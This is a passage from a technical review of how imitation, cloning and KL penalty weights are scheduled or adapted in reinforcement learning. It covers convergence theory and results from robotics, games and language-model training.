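Here V_N contains the program's estimated values and V\* contains the true optimal values of the original problem. Later passes shrink the distortion from earlier ones, so the most recent weights matter most. If the weight falls more slowly than γ^N, the sum is proportional to the current weight, and the error is guaranteed to shrink as fast as the weight. If the weight falls faster than γ^N, the old distortions shrink at the unpenalised rate, and the penalty does not slow the long-run rate of convergence. When the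 two rates are equal, the bound has an extra factor of N.

If the discount factor is 0.99, a weight multiplied by 0.999 at every pass is therefore in the slow case. Schedules such as 1/N are always in the slow case because the ratio between successive weights approaches 1.

Smirnova and Dohmatob tested the theory on a six-by-four grid with a cliff along the bottom row. Each ordinary step gave a reward of −1, and stepping onto the cliff gave −100. They used an entropy term, which acts here as a penalty for departing from the uniform policy, and counted the passes needed to reduce the error to 10⁻⁸. In a second version, wind pushed the learner one cell off course with a probability of 30 per cent.

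| Weight at pass N | Passes without wind | Passes with wind |
|---|---|---|
| Zero throughout | 18 | 31 |
| 0.45^N | 29 | 32 |
| 0.9^N | 166 | 54 |
| 1/N | 15,691 | 93 |
| 1/√N | 247,394 | 3,440 |

The discount factor was 0.9, so the second row is the fast case, the third is the boundary and the last two are slow. The results follow the order the theory predicts, but the size of the differences depends heavily on the task. A 1/N schedule needed almost 900 times as many passes as no penalty on the still grid, but only three times as many on the windy one.

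In these experiments the penalty could only slow the program down, because it already knew the environment and didn't need to explore. The penalty did change the policies along the way: under the 0.9^N schedule, the early ones kept well back from the cliff, and only later ones took the shortest route along its edge. Smirnova and Dohmatob acknowledge that a designer can't use their theorem to choose a schedule, since a learner that must explore may do worse if the weight falls too quickly.

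The theorem also requires a bounded penalty, because b_t has to be finite and go to zero. Entropy is bounded, since with n actions it never exceeds log n. A KL penalty is bounded only if the reference gives every action a probability of at least some q > 0, and then the divergence in any state is at most log(1/q). In the three-action example this bound is 3.00, so b_t is 3.00 times the weight. If the reference gives A zero probability, the divergence of a policy that picks A is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply. Its conclusion also fails in this case, because the penalised values converge to 0.8 instead of 1.

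A cloning loss is unbounded for every demonstrator, because it grows without limit as the learner's probability of taking a recorded action approaches zero. The theorem therefore doesn't cover it either, even though in a single decision the exact optimum of the combined objective always approaches the best task reward as the weight goes to zero. A bounded penalty is thus sufficient for convergence but not necessary.

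### When the learner can't represent the limit

All these results assume that the learner can adopt any policy, but a neural network can represent only some. When answers are either right or wrong, the penalised objective ranks one of these policies above another if its advantage in accuracy exceeds β times its extra divergence from the reference. At β = 0.02, a policy that is one percentage point more accurate ranks higher if its divergence is less than half a nat larger.

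*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* compares two imperfect policies for the five-answer example. The first is correct 93 per cent of the time and almost reproduces the filtered model's proportions. The second is correct 98 per cent of the time but gives answer 3 in 88 per cent of attempts. Their divergences from the reference are 0.44 and 1.22 respectively, so the second policy scores higher once β is below about 0.064. The filtered model would beat both at any small β if it were available, but when it isn't, lowering β can move the learner away from it.

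The same work tests this on a model small enough that every gradient can be calculated exactly. An answer is a sequence of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and it is correct if the first and last symbols match, so 9 of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The reference model's last symbol can depend on both earlier symbols, but the trained policy's can depend only on the middle one, not on the one it has to match.

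Eight randomly generated reference models were correct between 25 and 42 per cent of the time. Training at β = 0.02 raised their average accuracy to 99.6 per cent. The trained policies had an average total variation distance of 0.70 from the filtered model. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of answers, so it is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that never give the same answer. A direct search among policies with the same restriction found some with an average distance of 0.36.

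The restriction explains much of this concentration. If the last symbol depends only on the middle one, a policy that is always correct can pair each middle symbol with only one first symbol, so it can produce at most three of the nine correct sequences, for example by repeating the first symbol twice. A policy that spreads probability over more of them must make some errors, and at a small β the objective penalises errors far more heavily than lost variety.

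With one of the paper's reference models and a weight of β = 0.2, the trained policy gave 97 per cent of its probability to the three sequences that repeat a single symbol. At β = 0.1, the trained policy gave 97 per cent to the sequence 000 alone.

The restriction doesn't explain this last step from three sequences to one. A policy that divides its probability among 000, 111 and 222 in the reference model's proportions is also always correct, and it is closer to the reference than one that always produces 000, so it scores higher at every positive β. Its distance from the filtered model would be about 0.49, compared with about 0.67 for the trained policy. So although the paper attributes the collapse mainly to the limited policy class, part of it must come from gradient training getting stuck at a policy that scores lower than others in the class.

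Whether the collapse is a failure depends on the goal. For the original problem, 99.6 per cent accuracy is close to perfect, whereas the restricted policies that best matched the filtered model by forward KL averaged only 43 per cent. A designer who wants varied correct answers has a reason to prefer a policy between these extremes, but task reward alone does not provide such a reason.

A further test removed the restriction, so the learner could represent the filtered model exactly. Training from the reference model with a very small β still collapsed, because the strong early pull toward correct answers concentrated the policy before it could get near the filtered model. Starting from a policy already trained with a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse. Lowering β gradually can therefore lead to a different policy than using a small β from the start, even though the final objective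 is the same.

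## What annealed training runs end up with

Setting λ or β to zero restores the original problem, but it doesn't guarantee that the learner finds the solution. When the weight reaches zero, the learner still has the policy from earlier training and has to improve it by ordinary gradient steps in the remaining training time.

The three-action example shows how much the starting point matters. Suppose annealing leaves a softmax learner that picks only A or B, and a program can calculate every gradient exactly. With no imitation term, the log-odds of A grow at the rate

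$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=0.4\,\pi(A)\,\pi(B)$$

If o is the starting ratio of π(A) to π(B), the time until the two actions are equally likely is

$$T=\frac{1}{0.4}\Big(\frac{1}{o}-o-2\ln o\Big)$$

At a learning rate of 1, a learner that starts with A at 32 per cent, the optimum for β = 0.1, needs about 8 steps. From 5 per cent it needs 62, from 0.1 per cent about 2,500, and from one in a million about 2.5 million. A real learner estimates its gradients from samples, and in the last case a batch of thousands would usually contain no A. All four learners have the same objective, under which A is the best action.

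### How quickly to withdraw a teacher

Schmitt and colleagues' 2018 kickstarting experiments compared several schedules on the same tasks. The student learned 30 tasks in simulated three-dimensional worlds, including mazes, foraging and laser tag. Its network had 15 convolutional layers to process the images, while its teacher's had two. The weights in the table are values of λ, the weight on the kickstarting loss. Schmitt and colleagues scored each task as a percentage of human performance, capped at 100, and averaged the 30 results.

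| Training | Score at 1 billion frames | Score at 10 billion frames |
|---|---|---|
| Small network alone (the teacher) | 21.6 | 39.7 |
| Large network alone | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| Constant weight of 1 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Constant weight of 2 | 39.6 | 40.8 |
| From 1 to 0 by 1 billion frames | 41.3 | 59.4 |
| From 1 to 0 by 2 billion | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| From 1 to 0 by 4 billion | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| From 2 to 0 by 1 billion | 40.7 | 60.5 |
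| From 2 to 0 by 2 billion | 40.0 | 51.5 |
| From 2 to 0 by 4 billion | 39.2 | 50.3 |
| Weight tuned during training | 39.4 | 56.9 |

After one billion frames, every student with a teacher scored about 40, so it was almost impossible to tell from the early results which schedule would do best. The student with a constant weight gained only about one point over the next nine billion frames. It finished within two points of its teacher and more than ten points below the same network trained without a teacher. A student whose weight fell to zero by two billion frames finished nearly nine points above that network.

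Two of the slower schedules ended slightly below training from scratch. Lost time could explain the lower of the two. The large network needed 4.9 billion frames to go from 40 to 50 on its own. If that run's student was still near 40 when its weight reached zero at four billion frames, the same pace would take it to 50 at about 8.9 billion, which is roughly consistent with its final score of 50.3.

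The schedules that started at 1 and at 2 and reached zero by two billion frames both left eight billion frames without a teacher, but the students finished 9.3 points apart, so lost time doesn't explain the gap. The stronger early pull from starting at 2 may have left that student with a policy that was harder to improve. The gap could also be due to chance, because the comparison includes only one score for each schedule and no measure of spread.

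Each score is also the average of the best three learners in a population, so it reflects good runs rather than typical ones. The learners train in parallel using population-based training, a method that adjusts their settings during training. Every so often, a learner is compared with another chosen at random, and if the other is performing significantly better, the first copies its network and settings. The program also makes small random changes to the settings so that the population keeps trying new values.

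In the last row of the table, population-based training also chose λ. Learners whose λ held back their scores tended to copy others, and λ became almost negligible after two billion frames. The result was 3.9 points below the best hand-set schedule, but a designer has to run several schedules to find the best one. In the hand-set runs, population-based training still adjusted the learning rate and the weight on an entropy bonus.

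A temporary teacher can also let a student learn a task that it could not learn from reward alone. In laser tag against a single opponent, the players met so rarely that neither the network trained on all 30 tasks nor one trained only on this task learned to play. When Schmitt and colleagues gave the student a separate expert for each task, it mastered the single-opponent game by transferring what it had learned from the expert at the three-opponent version. Population-based training quickly reduced the weight on the incompetent single-opponent expert to zero.

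### Starting without the imitation term

Setting the weight to zero from the start can go wrong, even with a pretrained policy and the right objective. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes an example in Minecraft. The policy had learned to play from online videos, and reinforcement learning then rewarded it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. Skilled players usually need more than 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to make one. A randomly initialised policy earned almost no reward.

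During reinforcement learning, the researchers added a KL loss toward the frozen pretrained policy, citing AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, as a precedent. With this loss, a policy that had also trained on videos of the early game earned a reward of about 25 and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent of attempts. Without it, progress stalled after 100,000 episodes, and the policy obtained only early items such as logs, planks and crafting tables.

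The researchers attribute this to forgetting. While the policy was learning to collect logs, it had no chance to use the skills it would need later, so the reward did nothing to preserve them. The run without the KL loss therefore trained on the original objective throughout, but it lost the skills it needed to do well on that objective before it could use them.

Cho, Im and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, compared annealed, fixed and absent KL penalties in simulated robot tasks. The learners first trained on recorded data and then practised for 400,000 steps without access to the recordings. In the annealed version, β fell linearly to zero over the first 40,000 to 160,000 steps in the main experiments:

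$$\beta_t=\beta_0\,\max\Big(1-\frac{t}{T},\,0\Big)$$

Without a penalty, success rates collapsed early in practice on all three tasks in this comparison. A fixed penalty reduced the collapse but limited later improvement, especially in an ant-robot maze and one of the kitchen tasks. Annealing the penalty most consistently combined a stable start with a high final score.

Across the six main tasks, the annealed learner's average success rate rose from 46 to 96 per cent, while the next best method reached 84 per cent. Cho and colleagues chose the initial weight and annealing period separately for each task, so tuning may account for part of the lead. When they weakened the pretrained policy, the penalty made less difference to early stability because the policy had less skill to lose.

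They also tested a cloning loss on the recorded actions, with its weight either fixed or annealed to zero. The table gives the final success rate and the largest early drop, in percentage points, for two tasks. In the first, a robot arm has to complete four jobs in a kitchen, and in the second, a robot hand has to turn a pen to a target position.

| Added term | Kitchen: final success | Kitchen: early drop | Pen: final success | Pen: early drop |
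|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, weight 1, fixed | 96% | 68 | 97% | 57 |
| Cloning, weight 1, annealed | 99% | 69 | 95% | 62 |
| Cloning, weight 10, fixed | 57% | 22 | 93% | 7 |
| Cloning, weight 10, annealed | 99% | 11 | 98% | 15 |
| KL penalty, annealed | 100% | 6 | 100% | 14 |

A cloning weight of 1 was too low to prevent the early drop and had little effect on the final result, whether fixed or annealed. A fixed weight of 10 made the start much steadier, but final success on the kitchen task was 42 points lower than with the annealed version. The recordings for that task mix complete and incomplete demonstrations, which probably explains why copying them indefinitely reduced success so much.

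Starting with a stronger cloning loss and annealing it did not help in every environment. In an ant maze, raising the initial weight from 1 to 10 lowered final success from 94 to 85 per cent and increased the early drop from 23 to 31 points, although both weights fell to zero on the same schedule.

The comparison with the KL penalty is less controlled, because the cloning runs had continued access to the recordings and gradually removed a separate penalty on the learner's value estimates, which the KL runs held constant. The table is therefore better evidence about annealing than about which imitation term to choose.

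*Augmenting GAIL with BC for sample efficient imitation learning* (Jena, Liu and Sycara, 2020) found a similar trade-off. Higher constant cloning weights sped up early learning but lowered final performance, while a weight that halved every ten iterations gave both fast learning and the best final results. The evidence is indirect because the reward came from a second network that scored how closely the learner's behaviour resembled the demonstrations.

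The same work shows that two runs with the same final objective can end very differently. On a simulated walking task, learners that finished cloning before switching to the learned reward averaged 712. Those that annealed the cloning loss averaged 6,800, and those that never used it averaged 6,718. Jena and colleagues suggest that networks generalise less well after pretraining on part of the data. They ran only three random seeds for each method, but the gap is too large to be a minor difference in speed.

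### Learning that finishes before the annealing

A schedule that heads toward zero may still have substantial weight left when the learner has already solved the task. Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, taught a simulated five-fingered hand four skills, using 25 demonstrations of each. Their method, DAPG, first clones the demonstrations and then adds a cloning gradient to the reward gradient. At iteration k, the added gradient has the weight

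$$w_k=0.1\times 0.95^k\times \max_{(s,a)}A(s,a)$$

The last factor is the largest advantage in the learner's current batch. An action's advantage is how much more return it yields than the policy's average from the same state. The rationale for the decay was that the demonstrated actions are initially at least as good as the learner's, but shouldn't bias the learner once it performs about as well as the demonstrator.

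Rajeswaran and colleagues report how many iterations each task took to reach a 90 per cent success rate. From those numbers, we can calculate how much of the scheduled weight was left.

| Task | Iterations with DAPG | Share of initial weight left | Iterations with shaped rewards and no demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | 30 | 21% | 864 |
| Opening a door | 42 | 12% | 146 |
| Moving a ball | 52 | 7% | 880 |
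| Hammering a nail | 55 | 6% | 448 |

DAPG needed only a reward for completing the task. Without demonstrations, reinforcement learning with the same reward never learned three of the four tasks and took 2,900 iterations to learn the pen task. These results are strong evidence that demonstrations help learning, but the cloning gradient was still active when the learners reached 90 per cent success. Its scheduled weight doesn't fall below 1 per cent of its initial value until iteration 90. This calculation leaves out the advantage factor, which also changes during training.

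The demonstrator's remaining influence matters more when it has a different goal from the learner. In *REPAINT*, Tao, Genc and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated car with a reward for keeping to one lane, using a teacher trained to keep to the other. They gave the kickstarting loss an initial weight of 0.2 and multiplied that weight by 0.95 at each iteration. Learners with this teacher started well, but their best scores in the two versions of the task were 331 and 300, compared with 394 and 345 for learners trained alone.

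The learner without a teacher reached its best score after only 18 iterations in the first version and 22 in the second. At those points, the schedule would still have set the teacher's weight at 40 and 32 per cent of its initial value. If the students trained for about as long, the teacher was still pulling them toward the wrong lane, and we can't tell from the results what would have happened once the weight reached zero.

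The same rate of decay did not cause this harm on a slower task, in which a robot arm had to reach a target. Although the teacher had been trained with a penalty for being near the target, the student needed only 73 iterations to match the best score from training alone, which took 173. By then the weight had fallen to about 2 per cent of its initial value. The two tasks differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that the right rate of decay depends on how long the task takes to learn.

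Some schedules never reach zero. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, present CHORD, a method that trains a language model on expert solutions and on rewards at the same time. Its loss is

$$(1-\mu)\,L_{\mathrm{RL}}+\mu\,L_{\mathrm{BC}}$$

The weight μ falls from 0.9 to 0.05 over 200 training steps and then stays there. The cloning weight relative to the reward term, λ = μ/(1 − μ), therefore falls from 9 to about 0.053. These values aren't comparable with the weights in the three-action example because the reward term rescales its rewards.

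The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics, using solutions from DeepSeek-R1 as demonstrations. On the 2025 AIME, a competition exam, the model scored 17.9 per cent with the falling weight, 16.3 per cent when reward-only training started from the best supervised model, and 8.5 per cent with reward alone from the start. On MMLU-Pro, a broader test of reasoning, the model trained with the falling weight scored 43.3 per cent, slightly below the 45.8 per cent for reward alone.

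Keeping μ constant worked less well than lowering it during training. Even a constant 0.02, less than half of CHORD's final value, gave no significant improvement over training on reward alone. CHORD's advantage therefore came from the heavy imitation early in training, not from the small cloning term that remained at the end.

Zhang and colleagues also found an alternative to lowering the weight. They multiply the cloning loss on each token by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model currently gives that token. Suppose we do the same in the three-action example and treat the factor as a constant at each update. The loss's contribution to an action's effective reward changes from λπ_D(a)/π(a) to

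$$\lambda\,\pi_D(a)\,\big(1-\pi(a)\big)$$

This no longer grows without limit as the learner stops picking an action. When the learner always picks A, the effective reward is 1 for A and 0.8 + 0.8λ for B. A stays ahead as long as λ is below 0.25, so training can settle on the original problem's solution even when λ is above zero. The modified loss still fails the strict test for a hint, because a higher weight changes the result. It also does little to teach the model a token it almost never produces, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero.

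With a constant μ of 0.1, this version scored 62.5 per cent on AMC, another competition exam, compared with 60.8 per cent for the falling weight. It also scored 56.2 per cent on MMLU-Pro, well above the other methods.

### Why a trace of the demonstrator can last

A learner may keep behaving like its demonstrator after the weight on the imitation term reaches zero. It may never have tried anything better, it may have tried something better but learned too little from it, or the task reward may not favour any other behaviour.

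Cho and colleagues' failed experiments suggest that removing the penalty can't substitute for exploration. In one task, a robot hand had to carry an object to a target, and the pretrained policy almost never succeeded. They set β to zero from the first practice step, so the penalty could not have held the learner back, but the learner made no meaningful progress, and neither did the other methods they tested. In a very large ant maze, they annealed the penalty over the whole practice period, and the learner's success rate ended lower than it started. Keeping strong penalties throughout didn't significantly improve the final result either. They conclude that such tasks need better exploration.

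In Minecraft, more demonstrations taught the learner a step that exploration had missed. When reinforcement learning started from the general video-trained policy, the learner made furnaces but never smelted an iron ingot, probably because the starting policy almost never did so even with the right materials. After extra training on early-game videos before reinforcement learning, the learner did smelt iron ingots. Reinforcement learning still used the reward and a KL loss toward the starting policy, but it began from a better policy.

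Even when the learner tries better actions, small or misleading gradients can keep its policy from improving. Tao and colleagues tested this in the car task by copying the teacher's network into the student and then training on the new reward with no imitation term. After two hours, the car still showed the teacher's unwanted lane behaviour. The new reward penalised that behaviour, so it can't have persisted for lack of a penalty. They suggest that the learner was stuck at a local optimum, where no small change to the policy increases the reward. The run may also have been too short, since a learner starting from scratch took about 2.2 hours to reach its best score. If so, more training would help, which it wouldn't if the learner was stuck.

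The task reward may also not distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from other behaviour that works. In Rajeswaran and colleagues' hammering task, success meant driving the nail fully into the board, however the hand held the hammer. Learners trained with demonstrations moved smoothly, like a human, while those trained without them used odd grips and wrist movements. Once a human-like grip succeeds, the task reward gives the learner little reason to change it, even after the weight on the imitation term falls to zero.

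The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of demonstrations on style. The learners without demonstrations had shaped rewards, which may have encouraged some of the odd movements. For the pen task, the demonstrations came from another trained program, not a person. Rajeswaran and colleagues judged style from videos because they found it hard to measure.

A style that makes no difference during training can matter when conditions change. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained policies to move one particular ball, then changed its size and mass. The policy trained with demonstrations worked much better after the changes than the one trained with shaped rewards. The researchers attribute this to the robustness of human strategies. This gives a designer a reason to prefer that policy if they expect conditions to change, but not if they want only the original reward.

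The cause of a trace can be hard to identify, and the length of a language model's answers is an example. Zhang and colleagues measured average answer length in tokens for mathematics and for tool use, in which the model has to call software functions correctly.

| Training | Mathematics | Tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Expert solutions | 6,132 | 315 |
| Original model | 659 | 147 |
| Reward alone | 1,423 | 118 |
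| One pass of cloning, then reward alone | 1,322 | 119 |
| Best cloned model, then reward alone | 4,830 | 489 |
| Falling cloning weight | 6,081 | 197 |

The model trained with a falling weight on the cloning loss wrote mathematics answers almost exactly as long as the expert's. Its final weight was small but not zero, so the remaining cloning loss could have contributed. But the best cloned model also kept much of the expert's answer length after training on reward alone. A model cloned for a single pass did not, and its answers fell from an average of 9,966 tokens before reinforcement learning to 1,322 afterwards. The duration of cloning therefore affected answer length, even when the final stage used the same kind of reward.

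For tool use, where short answers work well, the model trained with a falling weight returned most of the way to the answer length that reward alone produced. In mathematics, the models that kept the expert's long answers were also more accurate than the one trained on reward alone. The reward-only model had apparently not learned to use longer reasoning to improve its accuracy, so a difference from it is not evidence that imitation moved a model away from the solution to the original problem.

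## Weights that respond to the learner's performance

A fixed schedule may end imitation of a useful demonstrator too early or continue imitation of a harmful one for too long. Several methods instead calculate the weight during training from a measure of whether imitation still helps. If the weight falls to zero wherever imitation conflicts with task reward, a policy that solves the original task can stay optimal without a schedule. Whether the weight falls to zero in those cases depends on what the method measures.

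### The Q-filter

To keep a cloning loss from tying the learner to weak demonstrations, Nair and colleagues introduced the Q-filter, which relies on a critic, a network that estimates Q-values. It applies the loss only where the critic rates the demonstrated action above the learner's own:

$$L=\sum_i \big\|\pi(s_i)-a_i\big\|^2\;\mathbb{1}\big[Q(s_i,a_i)>Q(s_i,\pi(s_i))\big]$$

The last factor is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The policy is deterministic, so π(s) is a single action.

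If the critic is exact and the learner's policy is optimal from every state, no action has a higher Q-value than the learner's own, so the loss is zero. Since the loss can't be negative and the policy already maximises task reward, the policy also maximises the combined objective at any weight. In the three-action example, when the learner always picks B, only the 5 per cent of records that show A contribute to the loss. Once it picks A, no record passes the filter.

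This argument fails if the critic is inexact. If it estimates A's reward at 0.75 instead of 1, the 80 per cent of records that show B pass the filter, and the loss pulls a learner that had found A back to B. The reward-based updates use the same critic, so they also push the learner towards B. If the critic instead overrates the learner's own action, the filter excludes useful demonstrations. *SCAPE* (2021), a method for robot control, uses the filter but warns that critics tend to overestimate Q-values, which makes small differences between policies hard to detect.

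Experiments with the filter have had mixed results. Nair and colleagues' robot arm stacked three blocks in 99 per cent of attempts with the filter, compared with 1 per cent for cloning alone. Removing the filter slowed learning on that task, but the filter didn't consistently help on taller stacks. *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2023) compared the filter with a cloning weight that fell linearly to zero, using 100 demonstrations from partly trained policies for each of three simulated robots.

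| Robot | Average demonstration | Q-filter | Linear decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,636 | 1,810 | 4,704 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,946 | 1,631 | 7,602 |
| Walker2d | 2,872 | 3,156 | 4,065 |

Two of the three filtered learners scored below the average demonstration. The researchers suggest that the critic's early mistakes weakened the guidance and that the filter's all-or-nothing decisions made the transition too abrupt.

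Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, address both problems by training several critics and using their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. One version of their method, SPReD-P, weights each demonstrated action by the estimated probability that it is better than the learner's:

$$p=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat Q(s,a_D)-\hat Q(s,\pi(s))}{\sqrt{\sigma_D^2+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

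The hats mark averages over the critics, σ_D and σ are the standard deviations of their estimates, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the learner picks A, the averages are correct, and both standard deviations are 0.2. A record showing B then gets a weight of 0.24. A single critic with errors of that size would let the record through 24 per cent of the time, so the weight produces the same average pull, but more steadily. The other version, SPReD-E, gives the record no weight because the average estimate is higher for the learner's action.

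Zhu and colleagues prove that both weights go to zero on inferior demonstrations if the critics converge to the optimal Q-values. This assumes that learning is already succeeding, so the proof shows that imitation won't disturb a successful run but leaves open whether a run will succeed.

On a two-block stacking task, SPReD-E reached 92 per cent success after ten million interactions. The original filter reached 4.8 per cent, and a filter that averaged several critics reached 14.4 per cent, so most of the gain came from the graded weights. On a block-rotation task, however, the filter with averaged critics did slightly better than SPReD-E. Nair and colleagues' own implementation of the original filter stacked two blocks 99 per cent of the time, so that filter can do much better than 4.8 per cent.

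### Imitating where the student can copy the teacher

ADVISOR, the method that Weihs and colleagues designed to bridge the imitation gap, calculates a weight for each state from how well the student could copy the teacher there:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_s\big[w(s)\,L_{\mathrm{BC}}(s)+(1-w(s))\,L_{\mathrm{RL}}(s)\big],\qquad w(s)=e^{-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\|\pi_{\mathrm{aux}})}$$

The auxiliary policy π_aux receives the same observations as the student and learns only by imitation. The weight is near 1 where π_aux reproduces the choices of the teacher π_T, so the student imitates the teacher there. Where π_aux can't reproduce them, the weight is small and the student learns mainly from reward. The setting α controls how quickly the weight falls.

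In the puzzle with four doors, the auxiliary policy gives each of the three code-free doors a probability of one third, so its divergence from the teacher is log 3. At α = 4 the weight is 1/81, equivalent to a cloning weight λ of 1/80. If we treat entering the code as one action, the formula for the cloning optimum implies that the student still opens a code-free door in about 0.75 per cent of attempts. The student therefore only approximates the original optimum, though a larger α makes the error smaller.

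A more serious problem is that an action can be easy to copy and still be bad. The student in the three-action example can copy the demonstrator exactly, so the divergence is zero, the weight is 1 and task reward has no influence. The student earns 0.69, less than it would under a cloning loss with any finite fixed weight. Weihs and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the teacher is optimal given what it can see.

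Even an optimal teacher can mislead a student that must act differently before it reaches the state where copying fails. In Tiger Door, the student can copy the teacher until the last junction, but by then it has passed the button. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a version of ADVISOR did about as well there as pure imitation.

On the door puzzle, ADVISOR earned 1.0, the most a student can earn without the teacher's information. Reinforcement learning alone earned 0, imitation alone −0.59, and the other combinations of the two −0.17. In a simulated building where the student had to reach given coordinates, ADVISOR succeeded 88.2 per cent of the time, compared with 79.0 for reinforcement learning alone and 78.2 for a fixed mixture. When the task was to find an object, reinforcement learning alone did slightly better than ADVISOR, succeeding 31.6 per cent of the time compared with 29.9.

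### Comparing the student with one that has no teacher

TGRL measures the benefit of the teacher more directly. Shenfeld and colleagues train a second policy, π_R, on task reward alone and require the main policy to earn at least as much:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi)+\alpha J_I(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi)\ge J(\pi_R)$$

J_I is the expected log-probability that the teacher gives to the student's actions. To handle the constraint, we add the main policy's lead in task reward to the objective, multiplied by a number ν that is never negative. Collecting terms gives

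$$J+\alpha J_I+\nu\,[J-J(\pi_R)]=(1+\nu)\Big[J+\frac{\alpha}{1+\nu}J_I\Big]-\nu J(\pi_R)$$

The main policy can't affect the last term, so it maximises task reward plus J_I with an effective weight of α/(1 + ν). This weight lies between 0 and α. The multiplier ν has to minimise the same expression, whose derivative with respect to ν is J(π) − J(π_R), so gradient descent with step size μ gives

$$\nu\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\nu-\mu\,[J(\pi)-J(\pi_R)]\big)$$

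When the main policy falls behind, ν rises and the teacher's influence shrinks. This agrees with the paper's Equation 7 and its stated intention. The algorithm listing has a plus sign instead, which would strengthen the teacher's influence when it was doing harm. The formula for estimating the difference in returns has the correct sign, so it does not cancel the mistake.

The three-action example shows how the update works. The imitation losses of 3.00 for A and 0.22 for B don't depend on the student's own probabilities, so the best main policy always picks a single action, apart from ties. It picks A when the effective weight is below 0.072 and B when it is above, the same threshold as for the KL penalty. The example starts with the paper's settings of α = 3 and ν = 9, but uses a step size of 10 to make the changes visible. Suppose the reward-only policy gradually discovers A.

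| Round | Reward-only policy earns | Main policy earns | ν after update | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 7 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 6 | 0.429 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 7 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 9 | 0.300 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 41 | 0.071 |
| 21 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 41 | 0.071 |

The teacher's influence grows while the main policy is ahead and shrinks afterwards. In round 21 the main policy switches to A, the difference becomes zero and ν stops changing. The main policy then solves the original problem, even though the effective weight remains positive. With the listing's plus sign, ν would fall to zero once the reward-only policy found A, and the main policy would keep picking B.

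The paper uses a step size of 0.003, at which the climb from 7 to above 40.6 would take about 56,000 rounds. But the researchers rescale the difference in returns, so the actual speed depends on that rescaling.

The guarantee is weak if the reward-only policy is poor. If that policy never finds A and settles on B, both policies earn 0.8, ν doesn't change and the main policy keeps picking B. If the reward-only policy levels off at 0.9, the solution to the constrained problem is to pick A and B half the time each, which also earns 0.9. At the corresponding multiplier, about 40.6, A and B tie, so a program that follows the updates may alternate between always picking A and always picking B.

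Shenfeld and colleagues prove that their procedure has no duality gap, meaning that the best value found by adjusting ν equals the best value of the constrained problem. The proof assumes that rewards and imitation penalties are bounded, so they clip the penalty for actions the teacher almost never takes. As a result, a low enough weight on the penalty can make even these actions worthwhile. They also assume that some policy earns strictly more than the constraint requires, which they ensure by lowering the required return slightly. For the limit of training, they assume that the reward-only policy's return rises steadily, but neural networks trained on samples often get worse before they improve. Even with all three assumptions, the result covers only the value of the constrained problem, in which the required return is still based on the reward-only policy's return.

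The second policy also requires more experience and computation, since it has its own network and collects half of the attempts. Both policies learn from all the attempts, and training each on only its own worked worse in the task where the researchers tested it. The reward-only policy therefore benefits indirectly from the teacher, which makes it harder for the main policy to beat but makes the comparison a weaker test of learning without a teacher.

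In the hardest experiment, a simulated hand had to turn a pen to a target position using only touch, but its teacher could observe the pen's position. Reinforcement learning succeeded 47 per cent of the time, imitation 54 and TGRL 73, close to the teacher's 78. TGRL also beat versions of itself with fixed weights.

Its results with weak teachers are consistent with the limits of the guarantee. With a teacher that succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts, the student still reached a 100 per cent success rate in Tiger Door. In a lava maze, where reinforcement learning alone never succeeded, the student reached only 65 per cent.

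### Capping the distance from the teacher

A cap on divergence also uses a multiplier, but it limits how far the student may move, whatever reward it could gain by moving further. Nazari, Jahani and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Forget Your Teacher*, maximise return while keeping the divergence D from the teacher at or below a limit δ. Their multiplier acts as the penalty weight β and follows the rule

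$$\beta\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\beta+\mu\,[D-\delta]\big)$$

The weight rises when the student's divergence from the teacher exceeds the cap and falls when it is below the cap. It can fall to zero if the cap permits an optimal policy. Otherwise the cap binds and the weight stays positive. In the three-action example, a cap of 0.475 on the reverse KL gives the same policy as a fixed penalty of β = 0.1, and that policy earns 0.863. Under the forward KL, which the researchers used in their experiments, a policy that always picks A has infinite divergence, so every finite cap excludes it.

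In one grid experiment, the student could leap over some walls that its teacher had always walked around. Without a cap on divergence from the teacher, it found a path with a divergence of about 0.89. With a cap of 0.3, it learned a different path with a divergence of about 0.23. The researchers wanted this result because they had in mind organisations that would accept a small correction to an existing procedure but not a wholly new one. For a designer with that aim, closeness to the teacher is part of the objective.

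COSIL, an earlier method that Shenfeld and colleagues used for comparison, adjusts the imitation weight to keep the student at a chosen distance from the teacher. With the best of eight distances for each task, it matched TGRL on three of four tasks, but its average performance across all eight distances was much lower.

### Adaptive weights for language models

Recent methods for language models apply similar ideas to a cloning loss on worked solutions. In their survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) distinguish methods that continuously adjust the balance between the cloning loss and the reinforcement-learning loss from methods that use only one of the losses for each question.

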